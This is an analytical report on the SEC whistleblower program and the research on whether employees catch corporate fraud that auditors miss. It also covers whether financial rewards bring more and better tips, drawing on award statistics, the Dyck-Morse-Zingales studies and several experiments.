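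Claims have also been arriving faster than the SEC decides them. In FY2024 the agency received 396 applications and issued 163 final orders. At that rate, one year's applications would take about two years and five months to resolve. A whistleblower whose tip led to a settled case within two years would therefore have waited between four and five years in total for a decision, or longer if earlier claims were still pending. Disputes can last much longer. The SEC sued Life Partners in 2012, and the dispute over the tipsters' award ended only in October 2025.

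The SEC's inspector general warned about this in December 2022 and made eight recommendations to make the program more efficient and prepare it for growth. The SEC accepted all eight, and the inspector general had closed them as resolved by late 2023. The whistleblower office also grew, from 13 full-time attorneys in FY2021 to 18 in September 2024. Yet the number of final orders fell every year over the same period, from 315 to 163. The SEC explained that claims often raise new legal questions and complicated facts, which is probably true but does not explain why the number fell by almost half.

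Payment can also come well after the award. The SEC paid out roughly $170 million in FY2025, but $110.3 million of that went to people whose awards dated from earlier years, according to Outten & Golden's *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026). New awards slumped that year, which the payment total alone does not show.

### The fall in FY2025 and the recovery in FY2026

Awards fell from $255 million in FY2024 to $60 million in FY2025. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* describes this as the lowest annual total since 2017. Awards then rose to more than two and a half times that level. Because of the delays, both changes mostly reflect tips sent years earlier and when the SEC ruled on them. The number of tips rose in FY2025 while awards fell, even excluding tips from serial tipsters.

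The number of people awarded began falling before new leadership took over the SEC in 2025. It dropped from 114 in FY2021 to 103, then 68, then 47 in FY2024, and stopped falling in FY2025. The sharpest change came in the spring of 2023, when awards went from 25 in one quarter to 12 in the next, according to the quarterly counts in the letter to Grassley. Awards were smaller in FY2025, and the $98 million case in FY2024 accounts for half of that decrease.

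FY2026 shows how much annual award totals depend on when the SEC issues its orders. In the first quarter, the SEC ruled on 24 claims and denied them all. Whistleblower Network News's count of 25 people awarded already included the $20 million award of 25 June, so most of the year's 65 awards must have come in roughly the last three months. If the fiscal year had ended in June, FY2026 would have looked like the worst year in a long time by number of people awarded.

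Signs of the recovery appeared a year earlier, in FY2025, when the SEC's staff made 82 preliminary recommendations to pay, far more than the 48 awards the commissioners granted. Sean McKessy, who was the first head of the whistleblower office and now represents whistleblowers, took this as a reason for optimism in Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026).

Outten & Golden's *SEC Whistleblower Program Results for FY2025* (2026) cites an SEC estimate that pending claims will probably produce between $218 million and $655 million in awards. Those figures are about 10% and 30% of $2.2 billion, and 10% and 30% are the program's minimum and maximum award rates, so the estimate appears to rest on about $2.2 billion in sanctions. If so, the SEC could keep announcing large award totals for a year or two even without another useful tip.

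### Fewer enforcement cases, and what that means for later awards

The longer-term outlook is worse because the SEC now imposes far less in sanctions. In FY2023 it filed 784 enforcement actions and obtained orders for nearly $5 billion. In FY2026 it filed 348 actions and obtained orders for $1.095 billion (SEC, 2026). That was 22% fewer actions than in FY2025, according to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*.

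Even these figures overstate what is available for whistleblowers. The 348 actions include 113 follow-on proceedings, in which the SEC tries to bar or suspend people from the securities business because of an earlier conviction or court order. The money includes $235 million that a court treated as already satisfied in a separate case the SEC did not bring. That leaves at most $860 million for the SEC to collect.

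If the SEC collected every dollar of this and paid a whistleblower the maximum 30% in every case, awards would total about $258 million, almost exactly what it granted in FY2024. The real figure will be much lower, since many cases involve no eligible whistleblower and some defendants cannot pay. Awards based on money that the Department of Justice and other authorities collect could make up some of the difference.

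The effect should start to show towards the end of the decade, when the SEC rules on claims from these cases, but it may be temporary. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, said that case counts and financial remedies are "not the only or most telling measures" of success. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the agency's leaders regard the year as a starting point and want the staff to open more cases in priority areas. Fewer people will have to do that work, because the SEC's headcount fell by 17% in FY2025. A single huge settlement could also greatly change a year's total.

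A potential whistleblower cannot forecast any of this, yet anyone who reports a fraud today depends on the SEC's willingness to bring a case two or three years from now. The promise of at least 10% is worth little if the agency is bringing half as many cases.

### What the tips contributed

The SEC calls whistleblowers "critically important" to its work, and its annual reports describe cases that support this. In one, an employee kept raising a problem internally until the employer investigated and reported itself to the SEC, which awarded the employee more than $37 million. In another, seven people shared more than $28 million for giving detailed information early in an investigation that returned millions of dollars to investors. A tip about an ongoing fraud helped the SEC limit investors' losses and earned an award of about $2 million. The SEC chose these examples, so they show what a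 good tip can do but don't indicate how useful tips typically are.

According to the FY2024 report, 27 of the 47 people who received awards that year prompted the SEC to open an investigation or examination, and 20 contributed significantly to one already under way. About 62% were insiders, such as current or former employees, and the rest were outsiders, such as investors and competitors. Thirty-seven of the awards were based on facts the person knew, four on the person's own analysis, and six on both. Outside analysts like Harry Markopolos can therefore win awards, but they are rare among recipients.

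It is harder to establish how much money the tips brought in, because the SEC blacks out the award percentages. *A Look At SEC CFTCs Record Year For Whistleblower Awards* (2024), a Law360 article by lawyers, estimates from the FY2024 awards that the sanctions behind them were about $855 million to $2.55 billion. The range is wide because an award can be anywhere from 10% to 30% of the money collected. The same arithmetic puts the sanctions behind all awards since 2012 at somewhere between $8 billion and $24 billion, including money that other authorities collected.

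The true figure may be near the lower end. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC payouts to whistleblowers plummet despite record surge in tips* (2023) reported that the program had recovered more than $6 billion and paid out nearly $2 billion. Those round numbers imply that whistleblowers received almost a third, slightly more than the legal maximum of 30%, so the recoveries must have been somewhat larger. But if the numbers are even roughly right, the SEC has tended to award close to the maximum. It certainly does so in smaller cases. In FY2024, it applied the presumption in favour of 30% about nine times out of ten where the maximum award was $5 million or less.

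As a rough estimate, whistleblowers seem to have earned awards in between a seventh and a fifth of the larger cases. The SEC posted notices for 148 covered actions in FY2021, 149 in FY2022 and 201 in FY2023. It granted awards in 28 covered actions in FY2024 and 31 in FY2025, most of which probably came from those earlier batches. Tips must have helped in more cases than the ones that led to awards, since the SEC also uses information from people who are ineligible or never apply.

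These figures do not show how many of the cases the SEC would have brought anyway. The 20 people who assisted open investigations in FY2024 did not start them, and another source might eventually have exposed some of the frauds that the other 27 reported.

The SEC has recently published less data that would help answer such questions. Its seven-page FY2025 report omits the number of applications, the proportion of insiders, and the split between people who prompted an investigation and people who assisted one. It also omits the number of tips that led to an investigation, the share of enforcement actions that drew on a tip, and how long claimants waited. The most useful record would show how many of each year's tips led to an investigation, a case and an award. The whistleblower office has had a new system for tracking claims since January 2022, so it could probably produce at least the later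 part of that record.

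## Do employees catch fraud that auditors miss?

In the best-known study of the question, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) identified who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees were first in 26 cases and outside auditors in 16. Employees therefore do sometimes expose frauds that auditors have not, but it is much less clear that they are better than auditors at exposing fraud. Award figures cannot show whether auditors would have missed the frauds that employees expose, because they cover only people who went to the SEC.

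### How the economists chose and coded the cases

The economists started with class actions, lawsuits brought on behalf of everyone who bought a company's shares. When a share price drops sharply, law firms look for a misleading statement that might explain the drop and sue over it. They do this so routinely that a serious fraud at a large company is unlikely to come to light without such a suit. A Stanford University database listed 2,171 of these suits for 1996 to 2004.

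Many such suits have little behind them, so Dyck and colleagues narrowed the list in stages:

- They kept only American companies with at least $750 million in assets, which left 501 suits.
- They removed suits that judges had dismissed, suits that settled for less than $3 million, and a few special types, such as disputes over how banks had allocated shares in new listings. That left 230.
- They read about those 230 and removed 14 in which managers could not have known that their optimistic statements would turn out wrong.

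The remaining 216 cases are alleged frauds. None reached a verdict, and companies that settled almost never admitted wrongdoing, so some cases may involve gross negligence or honest mistakes.

To find out who exposed each fraud, the economists searched a news archive and read about 800 articles per case. They looked for whoever set events in motion, which was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the internal whistleblower.

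A law student and at least one of the economists coded each case independently. A year later, the economists coded everything again without looking at their earlier answers. They also sent colleagues 70 pages of evidence and asked for corrections. Companies' shares lost an average of about 20% in the two days around the event the economists had picked out, which suggests that they usually identified the right moment.

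Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have good reasons to hide their part in exposing a fraud. The economists therefore credited short sellers with exposing a fraud if short selling was unusually heavy in the three months before it came out. Reassigning these cases raised the short sellers' total from 5 to 22.

### Who came first

The company's managers or board revealed the problem in 64 of the 216 cases, usually around a change of management or a financial crisis. Dyck and colleagues excluded these cases and calculated each group's share of the other 152.

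| First to expose the fraud | Cases | Share of cases | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| News media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients and competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
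| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

The last column gives more weight to cases with larger settlements and fines. The economists capped the largest amounts because Enron and Cendant, a travel and property group, would otherwise have dominated the results.

Some sources cite different figures. If the base is all 216 cases instead of 152, the employees' share falls to 12% and the auditors' to 7%. The 2007 draft by Dyck and colleagues put employees at 19%, auditors at 14% and the SEC at 6%.

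The economists' main conclusion was that no single group dominates fraud detection in the United States and that it "takes a village". Employees have only a slim lead over auditors. If the two groups had been equally likely to catch a fraud first, a gap of ten or more cases would still arise by chance about one time in six. Excluding healthcare, where the False Claims Act often offers whistleblowers a reward, the lead shrinks to 19 cases against 14.

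"Employee" is a broad category here. It includes an engineer, a management trainee and unionised maintenance workers, but also several senior finance executives and one newly appointed chief executive who forced his company to admit the fraud.

### What counts as a miss

Employees were the first to expose 26 of the frauds. In each case, an audit firm was already checking the company's accounts and had not publicly raised the alarm, so auditors missed these frauds in that limited sense.

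An auditor who didn't expose a fraud may still have suspected it and kept quiet, or may have been asking questions when the news broke. Some of the frauds also had little to do with the accounts. About 61% of the 216 cases involved restated or otherwise disputed accounts. Many of the others resembled the case of Sotheby's, an auction house that fixed prices with its rival Christie's. Shareholders sued because Sotheby's had not disclosed how much of its revenue depended on the price-fixing. The revenue was real, so an auditor could have checked every figure and found nothing wrong.

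The study also cannot measure how much fraud audits prevent. If an auditor makes a client correct its figures before publication, there is no fraud left for anyone to expose, and a manager who expects a careful audit may never attempt fraud. The study likewise cannot count fraud prevented by vigilant boards or by employees who get a problem fixed early.

By the same standard, employees missed far more frauds than they caught. Dyck and colleagues point out that few frauds, if any, can happen without several employees knowing, yet in 126 of the 152 cases someone else exposed the fraud first. Many of the employees involved presumably knew and said nothing, or told a manager who did nothing. Far more people could have spoken up than did. The shares in the table show who tends to speak first, but they are not success rates, because a large company has thousands of employees and only one audit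 firm.

### Why employees hear about fraud

Dyck and colleagues attribute employees' role in detecting fraud to their easier access to information. They draw on the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that useful knowledge is scattered among many people. Employees come across evidence of fraud during their ordinary work. George Galatis, an engineer at the power company Northeast Utilities, discovered misconduct while trying to keep up safety standards. At Cendant, accounting staff discovered it while merging the books of a newly acquired business. A short seller has to work from published accounts and industry trends, which takes much longer and often turns up nothing.

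To test this, the economists treated all ten groups in the table as possible detectors in every case and estimated which characteristics made a group more likely to catch the fraud first. Groups with access to inside information were about 15 percentage points more likely to do so than groups without it.

This supports the general idea but is weak evidence for comparing employees with auditors, because the economists counted both groups as having inside access. If access were all that mattered, auditors should have done about as well as employees, and perhaps better, since they are trained and legally required to examine accounts.

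Incentives probably explain more of the difference. Half of the 16 auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud was exposed by another outsider and 5% for large companies in general. The auditors who spoke up also didn't win significantly more new clients. The sample is small, but the gap is far too wide to be due to chance. This fits the old worry that auditors are paid by the companies they audit.

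The advantage of inside information seems to disappear when larger frauds are given more weight. The economists infer that the cost of gathering information is a barrier mainly in smaller frauds. A big fraud at a famous company gives outsiders enough reason to investigate, and the media's share rises from 13% to almost 24% with this weighting.

The inference is weaker than it sounds. A handful of very large cases makes the effect of inside access hard to measure, but that doesn't show the effect is absent. Weighting hardly changed the employees' own share, and their lead over auditors grew. The regression estimate of the effect fell by about a quarter, from 0.60 to 0.46, while its margin of error grew by roughly 70%. The effect was still statistically significant in another version of the weighted test, which also allowed for the special roles of auditors, the SEC and law firms.

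### Tips that the coding hides

Crediting one detector per case hides some contributions. The economists acknowledge that an employee may have secretly tipped off the journalist, analyst or regulator who got the credit. They credited the media only when the story mentioned no source, named or anonymous, but a careful reporter may leave out any hint of one. An employee's complaint to the board could also lead the company to announce the problem itself. Unless the press reported the complaint, the case would fall among the 64 that the economists set aside.

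All of this would understate the employees' role, but the coding also hides some of the auditors' work. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) counts a fraud as auditor-detected even if the company or an analyst announced it, provided that the auditor had already qualified its opinion on the accounts for a related reason. An auditor qualifies its opinion when it cannot fully vouch for the figures. On this wider definition, auditors detected 21 frauds between December 2001 and the end of 2003. That is more than the 16 credited to auditors over the whole period of the 2010 study, and not far short of the 26 credited to employees.

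The economists repeated their count using only the 112 cases with the clearest evidence of who detected the fraud. Employees detected 19% of these and auditors 12%, almost the same ratio as before. This makes it less likely that careless coding explains the result, but the count would still miss any tip that was never disclosed.

### After the 2002 reforms

The rules for auditors changed soon after Enron and WorldCom failed. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act stopped audit firms from selling consulting services to the companies they audited, put those companies' independent directors in charge of hiring and firing auditors, and required closer checks on internal controls. A new auditing standard in October 2002 gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud. The collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, also showed other firms that missing a fraud could destroy them.

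Dyck and colleagues split their 152 cases according to whether the alleged fraud ended before or after Sarbanes-Oxley passed in July 2002. Auditors were the first to expose it in 7 of the 114 earlier cases (6%) and 9 of the 38 later ones (24%). Employees' share fell from 18% (21 cases) to 13% (5 cases), while the SEC's rose from 5% to about 10%.

The employees' lead in the overall figures comes entirely from the period before the reforms. Afterwards, auditors caught more cases than employees, nine against five, although employees still led by 24% to 18% when cases were weighted by size. With so few cases, coding two or three of them differently could reverse either result. The rise in the auditors' share is statistically significant, but the fall in the employees' share is not.

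The economists took the fall in employees' share as a sign that the legal protection in Sarbanes-Oxley had not brought more employees forward. That may be right, but a falling share is poor evidence for it. The shares add up to 100%, so when auditors catch more fraud, the other groups' shares fall even if those groups catch as much as before.

The study also cannot separate the causes of the auditors' improvement, because the reforms arrived almost together. Part of the improvement may also have been temporary. Arthur Andersen had audited roughly a fifth of large listed companies, and after 2001 all of them had to find new auditors, who had good reason to be suspicious.

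### How much fraud nobody catches

Arthur Andersen's collapse gave Dyck and colleagues a way to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. Journalists, short sellers, investors and new auditors scrutinized Andersen's former clients more closely than other companies. If both groups had been committing fraud at the same rate, comparing how much was caught in each should show how much is usually missed.

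Suppose that detectors exposed fraud at 3 in every 100 former Andersen clients but at 1 in every 100 other companies. If the real rate was the same in both groups, then ordinary scrutiny was catching at most a third of it. The calculation is simply:

Share of fraud detected in normal times = rate exposed at other companies ÷ rate exposed at former Andersen clients

The economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, so that nobody had started or avoided a fraud because of the extra scrutiny, and that came to light by the end of 2003. They did this for four kinds of misconduct:

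| Type of misconduct | Cases | Estimated share normally detected |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud detected by auditors | 21 | 29% |
| Restated accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud of all kinds, from class actions | 63 | 47% |
| SEC accounting enforcement cases | 59 | 52% |

Their preferred estimate combines the top two rows, because heightened scrutiny was most likely to uncover problems in the accounts. By this estimate, 33% of corporate fraud is detected (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%), which would leave about two-thirds undetected.

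The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other auditors' clients. The economists checked eight measures of actual or likely misreporting for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. They also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny had faded, and found no statistically significant difference between the groups. This second check is weaker for securities fraud because the estimate was still 63% and rested on only 53 cases.

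The estimate also depends on the scrutiny having uncovered every fraud at the former Andersen clients. Some surely stayed hidden, which would make the true share detected even lower than a third.

From this the economists estimate that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a range of 7% to 14%. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing a fraud that later came out, and dividing 3.4% by the 33% detection rate gives about 10%. That rate is based on problems in the accounts. The estimated rate for securities fraud as a whole was 47%, which would lower the total to about 7%. The economists also estimate that 41% of companies a year misreport in some way, excluding clerical errors, but much of that would not amount to fraud.

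Other methods also give high estimates. *Fraud Power Laws*, a paper on how small frauds grow into large ones, cites a 2018 estimate by Zakolyukina that 10% to 22% of firms misreport each year. That estimate comes from a statistical model of how managers manipulate earnings and does not depend on Andersen.

If these estimates are roughly right, the comparison between employees and auditors covers only the third of frauds that are detected. Some employees must know about much of the rest. Nobody can tell from data on detected frauds how many of these employees would report for a reward and how many are too deeply involved to do so.

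The Andersen episode also suggests that auditors miss some frauds they are able to find. Auditors detected fraud at former Andersen clients at about 3.4 times the rate elsewhere. The profession had not learned new techniques in those two years, but the new auditors were looking at unfamiliar books and had strong reasons to avoid blame for a predecessor's mistakes. The figure is based on only 21 cases, but it makes auditors' willingness to look for fraud seem at least as important as their ability to detect it.

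### Thefts from employers

ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) reports much larger numbers. It is the latest survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, whose members described 2,402 cases they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, internal audit 15%, management review 13% and external audit about 3%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so they accounted for roughly a quarter of all detections, about eight times as many as external auditors.

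External auditors had been checking the accounts at 83% of the organisations. Their apparently poor record matches the figures that Harry Markopolos gave Congress in 2009, but most of the cases differ in kind from those the SEC pursues. About 90% involved someone stealing or misusing the employer's assets, for example by submitting false invoices. Only 6% involved false financial statements, and just a quarter of the victims were public companies.

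The typical loss was $104,000, too small to affect the accounts of a large company. An auditor looking for errors big enough to mislead investors could reasonably pass over it. The frauds that external auditors did find tended to be bigger. In the survey's detailed loss figures, the median loss was $334,000 for frauds found by external audit, compared with $138,000 for those found by a tip.

Reporting theft also differs from reporting securities fraud in whom the employee has to accuse. An employee who sees a colleague padding expenses can tell a supervisor, who will often be grateful. Whistleblowers told supervisors more often than anyone else. But if the finance director is inventing revenue, the employee has to accuse the people in charge. A high rate of tips about theft is therefore weak evidence of how many employees would report fraud by their own bosses.

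The sample has its own bias because it contains only cases that a fraud examiner investigated and chose to submit. Some of ACFE's conclusions also go beyond what its data support. It says employees with fraud awareness training were more than twice as likely to submit a useful tip, because 71% of employee whistleblowers had such training and 29% did not. But 67% of the organisations offered training, so we would expect a figure close to 71% even if training made no difference.

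Still, tips have been the most common way to detect fraud in all 14 editions of the survey since 1996. For theft within organisations, the evidence seems solid that people report more cases than external auditors find.

### Reports that stay inside the company

The study of class actions could not include the many reports that never reach the public. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses records of nearly two million reports made through internal hotlines at more than 1,000 listed American companies, obtained from NAVEX Global, the largest supplier of such systems. Of the people who stated their connection to the company, 92% were employees.

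Congress required these channels for accounting complaints, but about 55% of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination. Only 0.7% concerned accounting and finance, which is fewer than 14,000 reports, or about a dozen per company. The number of reports that bear on fraud is higher, because another 16% fell under business integrity, which includes bribery and falsified company records.

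Companies with more internal reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits, even though more reports could mean more wrongdoing. Stubben and Welch gave figures from an earlier draft in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). A company whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher, a sizeable but not extreme difference, had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

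Stubben and Welch interpret their results to mean that every company has problems, and that reports let managers deal with them before they grow. This is plausible, but a well-run company might both encourage reports and stay out of court for other reasons. The lawsuits and fines also cover much more than fraud. Stubben and Welch don't compare employees with auditors, so their results support the view that employees know useful things but don't show that auditors missed them.

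Stubben and Welch also found that accounting reports became a smaller share of the total after Dodd-Frank began offering rewards for going to the SEC. Some employees may have taken their information there instead. But the share would also have fallen if personnel complaints had grown, and in the 2018 draft they found no evidence that companies with busier hotlines had more or fewer reports to regulators.

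Employees have kept using the hotlines. NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports from 4,052 organisations with about 77 million employees. In a separate summary, NAVEX puts the 2025 median at a record 1.65 reports per 100 employees, up from 1.57 in each of the previous two years. NAVEX sells these systems and its customers are not a random sample, but it has little obvious reason to misstate the number of reports.

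In their 2018 draft, Stubben and Welch found that companies whose accounts showed more signs of earnings manipulation used their hotlines less, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. They could not tell whether busy hotlines discourage manipulation or whether managers who manipulate earnings also neglect the hotline. If managers are neglecting the hotline, internal reporting is weakest in the companies where employees would have the most to report, and the SEC may be their only remaining place to report fraud.

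## Does paying for information bring more and better tips?

Large rewards probably do bring in more reports, and in the best study of real cases the quality of reports did not fall as rewards rose. In some settings, though, payment has made people less willing to report. A simple inequality shows how both can happen. An employee who weighs up the consequences should report a fraud if

p × A + M > q × C

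- p is the chance that the report leads to a successful case, and A is the award if it does.
- M is the moral value of reporting, meaning the amount of money the employee would give up to do the right thing.
- q is the chance of retaliation, and C is what retaliation would cost the employee.

Suppose an accountant with $400,000 in savings discovers a fraud (all figures are invented). Reporting it brings a 5% chance of a $4 million award, worth $200,000 on average, and the accountant values the morality of reporting at $20,000. Reporting also brings a 50% chance of retaliation costing $300,000, or $150,000 on average. The expected benefit of $220,000 exceeds the expected loss of $150,000, so the accountant should report.

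A cautious person may still stay silent. The accountant has a 95% chance of getting no award and, if the award and the retaliation are independent, a 47.5% chance of losing $300,000 with no award. Economists often model caution by assuming that each doubling of a person's wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. On that assumption, and ignoring the moral value of reporting, reporting is as bad for the accountant as losing about $167,000 for certain. Doubling the award to $8 million only reduces that equivalent loss to $159,000, while halving the chance of retaliation reduces it to $76,000.

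M is fixed in the inequality, but it may depend on the award. If taking money makes reporting feel like selling out a colleague, M falls as A rises, which economists call crowding out. If the drop in M is larger than the increase in p × A, the award makes the employee less likely to report.

### Fraud in healthcare companies

The best-known evidence for rewards comes from a study of corporate fraud by Dyck and colleagues. The government pays many healthcare bills, so employees who expose fraud in that industry can often seek a reward through a qui tam suit. Among frauds exposed by someone outside the company's management and board, employees were the first to expose 7 of 17 healthcare cases (41%) and 19 of 135 cases in other industries (14%). A gap this wide would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

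The economists tested two other explanations for the healthcare gap. One was that employees might feel a stronger duty to speak up in sensitive, heavily regulated industries like healthcare, but employees in regulated industries generally were no more likely to expose a fraud. The other was that healthcare companies might have fewer layers of management, which would let more employees see what executives do. Employees did expose fraud more often in industries with flatter hierarchies, but the healthcare gap was just as large after accounting for this.

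The individual cases fit the idea that rewards mattered, though there are very few of them. The economists' list of employee whistleblowers includes seven healthcare companies. If healthcare employees had exposed fraud at the same rate as employees elsewhere, they would have exposed only two or three of the 17 healthcare frauds, or four or five fewer. The economists recorded a qui tam suit at four of the seven companies (Apria, Columbia/HCA, Olsten and Quorum), which is about the size of that gap. However, one executive, Donald McLendon, accounts for both Columbia/HCA and Olsten. They recorded no reward suit at the other three companies. At HealthSouth, a vice president seems to have come forward to limit his own legal liability, and at PhyCor the whistleblowers were doctors who wanted better working conditions.

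Other differences between the industries could also explain part of the gap. Many clerks and clinicians handle billing, so more people may know about billing fraud than about a false entry at head office. The False Claims Act also protects employees from retaliation, which makes reporting less risky. A qui tam suit leaves a record of who started the case, but an employee who tips off a journalist may never be credited, so the 14% figure for other industries may be too low.

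Dyck and colleagues also looked for signs that rewards encourage baseless accusations. By their counts, their screening removed 13 of 30 class actions in healthcare as frivolous, compared with 272 of 471 elsewhere. The comparison is not very informative, because shareholders, not whistleblowers, bring class actions. A hospital employee could send the government a worthless tip without affecting these numbers.

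### Court rulings that raised the reward

A better test would change the reward in some places and not in others. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, came close to this by studying 5,138 whistleblower suits filed under the False Claims Act between 1994 and 2012. American district courts must follow the rulings of the appeals court for their region, and three appeals courts made rulings that raised what a whistleblower could expect to win:

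- In 1994 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the Department of Justice could not block a settlement in a case it had not joined. A company could then offer the whistleblower more money in return for a wider release from liability.
- In 2002 the Eighth Circuit ruled that damages could exceed the amount claimed in the original complaint.
- In 2007 the Seventh Circuit allowed penalties far larger than the damages.

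Dey and colleagues found that the number of suits in the affected district courts rose by 6.9% after the rulings, relative to other district courts. The average district court received fewer than three of these suits a year, so the increase amounts to roughly one extra suit per court every five years. Whistleblowers do not seem to have just moved their suits from other courts, since filings in the unaffected courts did not fall.

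The suits also seemed to get slightly better. The Department of Justice spent 36.5% longer investigating the average suit before deciding whether to join it. The share of suits it joined rose by about 3 percentage points, as did the share that ended in a settlement. If larger rewards had mainly attracted people with nothing to report, these shares should have fallen.

This is good evidence against a flood of worthless claims, but weaker evidence that the information improved. As the economists point out, the Ninth Circuit's ruling gave the Department a new reason to join cases, because joining was now the only way to stop a settlement it disliked. Cases that the Department joins are much more likely to settle, so the intervention and settlement rates could have risen in that region even if the tips were no better. The economists also found much smaller changes after the rulings in suits that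 the government had started itself. That makes a general increase in enforcement an unlikely explanation, but the Department's new reason to join cases could still explain the rise, since it didn't apply to the government's own suits, where the Department already controlled the settlements.

Critics also worry that rewards will lead employees to go to the authorities without first telling their employer. Dey and colleagues read the complaints in 1,335 suits by employees and found that most of the employees had first raised the problem internally. The rulings did not measurably change that share, and the estimate makes a fall of more than about 1.5 percentage points unlikely. These records do not include employees who complained internally and never sued.

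The rulings made an already generous reward somewhat larger, so the study does not measure the effect of introducing rewards in a country that has none, which could be much bigger. The effect of rewards could also differ at the SEC, where a whistleblower cannot pursue a case alone if the agency drops it.

The records give a real figure for the expected reward, the left-hand side of the inequality. About 18.5% of suits settled, the average settlement was $3.8 million, and whistleblowers received about 20% of the money, so the expected reward was roughly $140,000. Rewards arrived an average of four years after filing. As in the invented example, the average is a poor guide to what most people get, because more than four in five suits produced no settlement.

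### Laboratory experiments

Researchers studying real cases see only the reports people made. In a laboratory, they can also assign rewards at random and observe who stays silent.

In *Whistleblowing*, Schmolke and Utikal (2016) divided 505 experiment participants into groups of five and gave each person 100 points. One player could gain 20 points by making a change that also gave a second player 20 and took 40 from a third. Everyone except one uninvolved player learned of the choice. One of the informed players could then give up 6 points to tell the uninvolved player, who could punish the wrongdoer by taking points away.

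Some groups had no incentive to report. In others, players were rewarded with 10 or 50 points for reporting, or fined 10 or 50 points for staying silent. In the last version, the instructions said only that informed players were obliged to report. Rewards, fines and the instruction alone all made reporting more likely, and fines had the strongest effect. People who had lost points were more willing to report than those who had gained or were unaffected.

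Fines may work best because people hate losing money more than they enjoy gaining it. But they would be hard to use against corporate fraud, because a regulator can fine employees for staying silent only if it finds out what they knew. Rewards avoid this problem because people with information identify themselves.

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, ran a more realistic experiment with 471 participants. Each "firm" had a manager and two employees, who first did team tasks designed to build loyalty. The manager could then break the law, which doubled a fund that all three shared but made six members of the public lose money. Each employee decided in advance whether to report a manager who did this. Reporting cost the employee $2.50, but in half of the sessions it also earned a $5 reward.

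The economists also varied, between sessions, whether members of the public knew that the manager's crime cost them money and whether the public could send whistleblowers a smiling or frowning face.

| Public knows it is harmed | Public can send faces | Employees who would report, no reward | Employees who would report, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 19% | 59% |
| No | Yes | 9% | 40% |
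| Yes | No | 23% | 21% |
| Yes | Yes | 18% | 57% |

Rewards at least tripled reporting in three of the four settings and had no effect in the fourth. When the public knew about the harm, the chance of a smiling face increased reporting only if there was also a reward. Butler and colleagues had expected the opposite, that a reward would make public approval a weaker motive because a paid whistleblower would look greedy. They suggest that money may have displaced a private moral motive in the fourth setting, but they did not design the experiment to test this. Each percentage in the table comes from only about 26 employees on average, so the exception needs to be replicated before anyone bases a theory on it.

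Together, these experiments show that a small payment can persuade people to report someone even when they benefit from that person's wrongdoing. They are much weaker evidence about a bounty like the SEC's. Participants who reported were sure of the money, apart from the random draws that decided which choices counted, so p in the inequality was close to one. They also could not suffer retaliation or damage to their careers. Real employees face a small chance of a large award several years later, and nobody has reproduced that in a laboratory.

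Players in these games also could not make false accusations, because a report revealed what the other player had actually done. The results therefore cover only the number of reports, not their quality.

### When payment backfires

The clearest evidence of crowding out comes from *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing* (Fiorin, 2021), a field experiment with 2,040 employees at 151 schools in Afghanistan, where surprise inspections had found about 18% of staff missing. The employees answered a confidential phone survey about which colleagues had been absent. Fiorin offered some of them a payment for each absent colleague they named and others nothing. Separately, some employees heard that the ministry might see their answers and punish the absentees, while others received a guarantee that it would not.

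| | Reported an absence, no payment | Reported an absence, with payment |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues might be punished | 15% | 10% |
| Colleagues would not be punished | 6% | 12% |

Payment almost doubled reporting when a report could do no harm, but the same payment cut reporting by about a third when a report could get a colleague punished. The payment was large enough to motivate employees, since it worked in the harmless version. Without payment, employees reported more often when punishment was possible, which suggests that many did want something done about absence. They seem to have objected to making money from a colleague's punishment. In a later survey of school staff, 58% thought it right to report an absent colleague without a reward, but only 31% thought it right to do so for one.

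Payment did not make the reports less accurate. Employees whom inspectors had found absent were about three times as likely to be named as those who were present, whether or not the person naming them was paid.

It is uncertain how far this applies to securities fraud. The Afghan staff were informing on people they worked with every day, often in small communities where families knew each other. An employee who reports a finance director for inventing revenue is accusing someone more powerful, on behalf of investors who have lost money, and may feel less guilty about being paid. A possible award of several million dollars could also outweigh considerable guilt. The Afghan staff's situation is closer to that of a junior accountant whose report would expose a colleague at the next desk.

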